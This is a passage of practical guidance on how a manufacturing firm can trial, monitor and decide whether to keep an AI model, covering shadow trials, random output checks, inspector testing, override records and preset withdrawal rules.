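Even if a model has performed well elsewhere, the firm should begin with a shadow trial, in which nobody acts on the model's output. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026) warn in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* that models trained on one machine or in one factory often perform poorly in another. The Norwegian weather forecasters also wanted months of testing alongside their existing models.

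Engineers should record their own judgement before they see the model's output. This lets the firm compare the two fairly, and may also improve decisions. *Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 paper, reports that combining independent human and AI judgements improves accuracy. If the trial shows that the engineers and the model make different mistakes, the firm may do better to average their estimates than to show engineers the model's answer and rely on them to weigh it correctly.

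The trial has to score every case, or a random sample of every kind of case, not just those that attract attention. Suppose an engineer and a model each judge whether 1,000 castings are sound, and they disagree on 100. Testing those 100 shows which of them is more often right, but doesn't reveal castings that both misjudged. If both were wrong on 2% of the other 900, 18 mistakes would go unnoticed. The firm could test 150 of the 900 at random. If it found no mistakes, it could be 95% confident that both were wrong on less than about 2% of the 900.

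Once engineers start using the model, the firm should keep checking a random sample of its outputs. Engineers who use the cost-benefit rule to decide which outputs to test will naturally pick the suspicious ones. Those tests find more errors per dollar, but the firm needs random checks to estimate how often the model is wrong overall. If 1% of a model's outputs are wrong, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one of the errors.

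The inspectors need testing too. In the experiment on articles about threatened animals, people who could read the whole source still missed about a quarter of the errors. Inspectors who missed that many would report an error rate of 0.75% when the true rate was 1%. The firm can measure the share its inspectors miss by adding known errors to the sample, provided it removes them before anyone acts on the results.

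Engineers should also record their reasons when they override the model, because only some overrides reflect information the model lacks. The car parts merchants' overrides raised profits on new parts and lowered them on old ones, and a firm can discover such a pattern only if it knows the reason for each override. If many engineers write that a sensor had just been replaced, the developers can add sensor replacements to the model's inputs.

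*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment with 752 people who had relevant knowledge that the AI lacked. Showing them the AI's reasoning made them agree with the AI more and use their own knowledge less. An engineer should therefore write down anything unusual about a case before she reads the model's explanation. It would also help to ask her why she accepted the model's output, at least in a random sample of cases. If only overrides require paperwork, a busy engineer has an incentive to accept whatever the model recommends.

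Finally, the firm should set a rule in advance for extending or withdrawing the model's use. Participants in the 2015 experiments were less willing to use a model after seeing its errors, even though it had outperformed them, and a rule could guard against that reaction. Suppose the current method is wrong in 2% of cases, and the shadow trial suggests that the model is wrong in 1%. The firm could check the next 1,000 outputs and extend the model's use only if it finds fewer than 15 errors. A model with a true error rate of 1% would fail this test about 8% of the time, and one with a rate of 2% would pass about 10% of the time. A manager who gave up after the third error would almost certainly drop the model with the 1% error rate before the thousandth case.

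*Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025), a workplace study of advertising designers, describes a designer who completely lost trust in a tool for scoring adverts after one strange result. In a project aimed at women, the tool had given a high score to a picture of the Earth exploding. Another designer came to trust the tool more when a design's score rose after the designer added elements of a benchmark design. Designers regarded a fixed rule, that a design's score should exceed a baseline, as a good compromise. That rule applied to individual designs, so it only indirectly supports a rule about whether to keep the tool.

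A single error can reveal a fault that affects many other cases, so counting errors isn't always enough. If a model confuses kilonewtons with newtons, the firm should stop using it at once, even if it has made only one error in 1,000 cases. The rule should list such faults in advance, along with changes that require a new trial, such as retraining or a new steel supplier. It should also set out stages for extending the model's use, starting with work that engineers can recompute or inspect and ending with decisions where a failure would be both catastrophic and too rare to measure.

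The firm can withdraw a model only if its engineers can still do the work without it, so they should keep doing a random share of cases by hand before seeing the model's answer. This keeps them in practice and shows whether the model is still better than they are.
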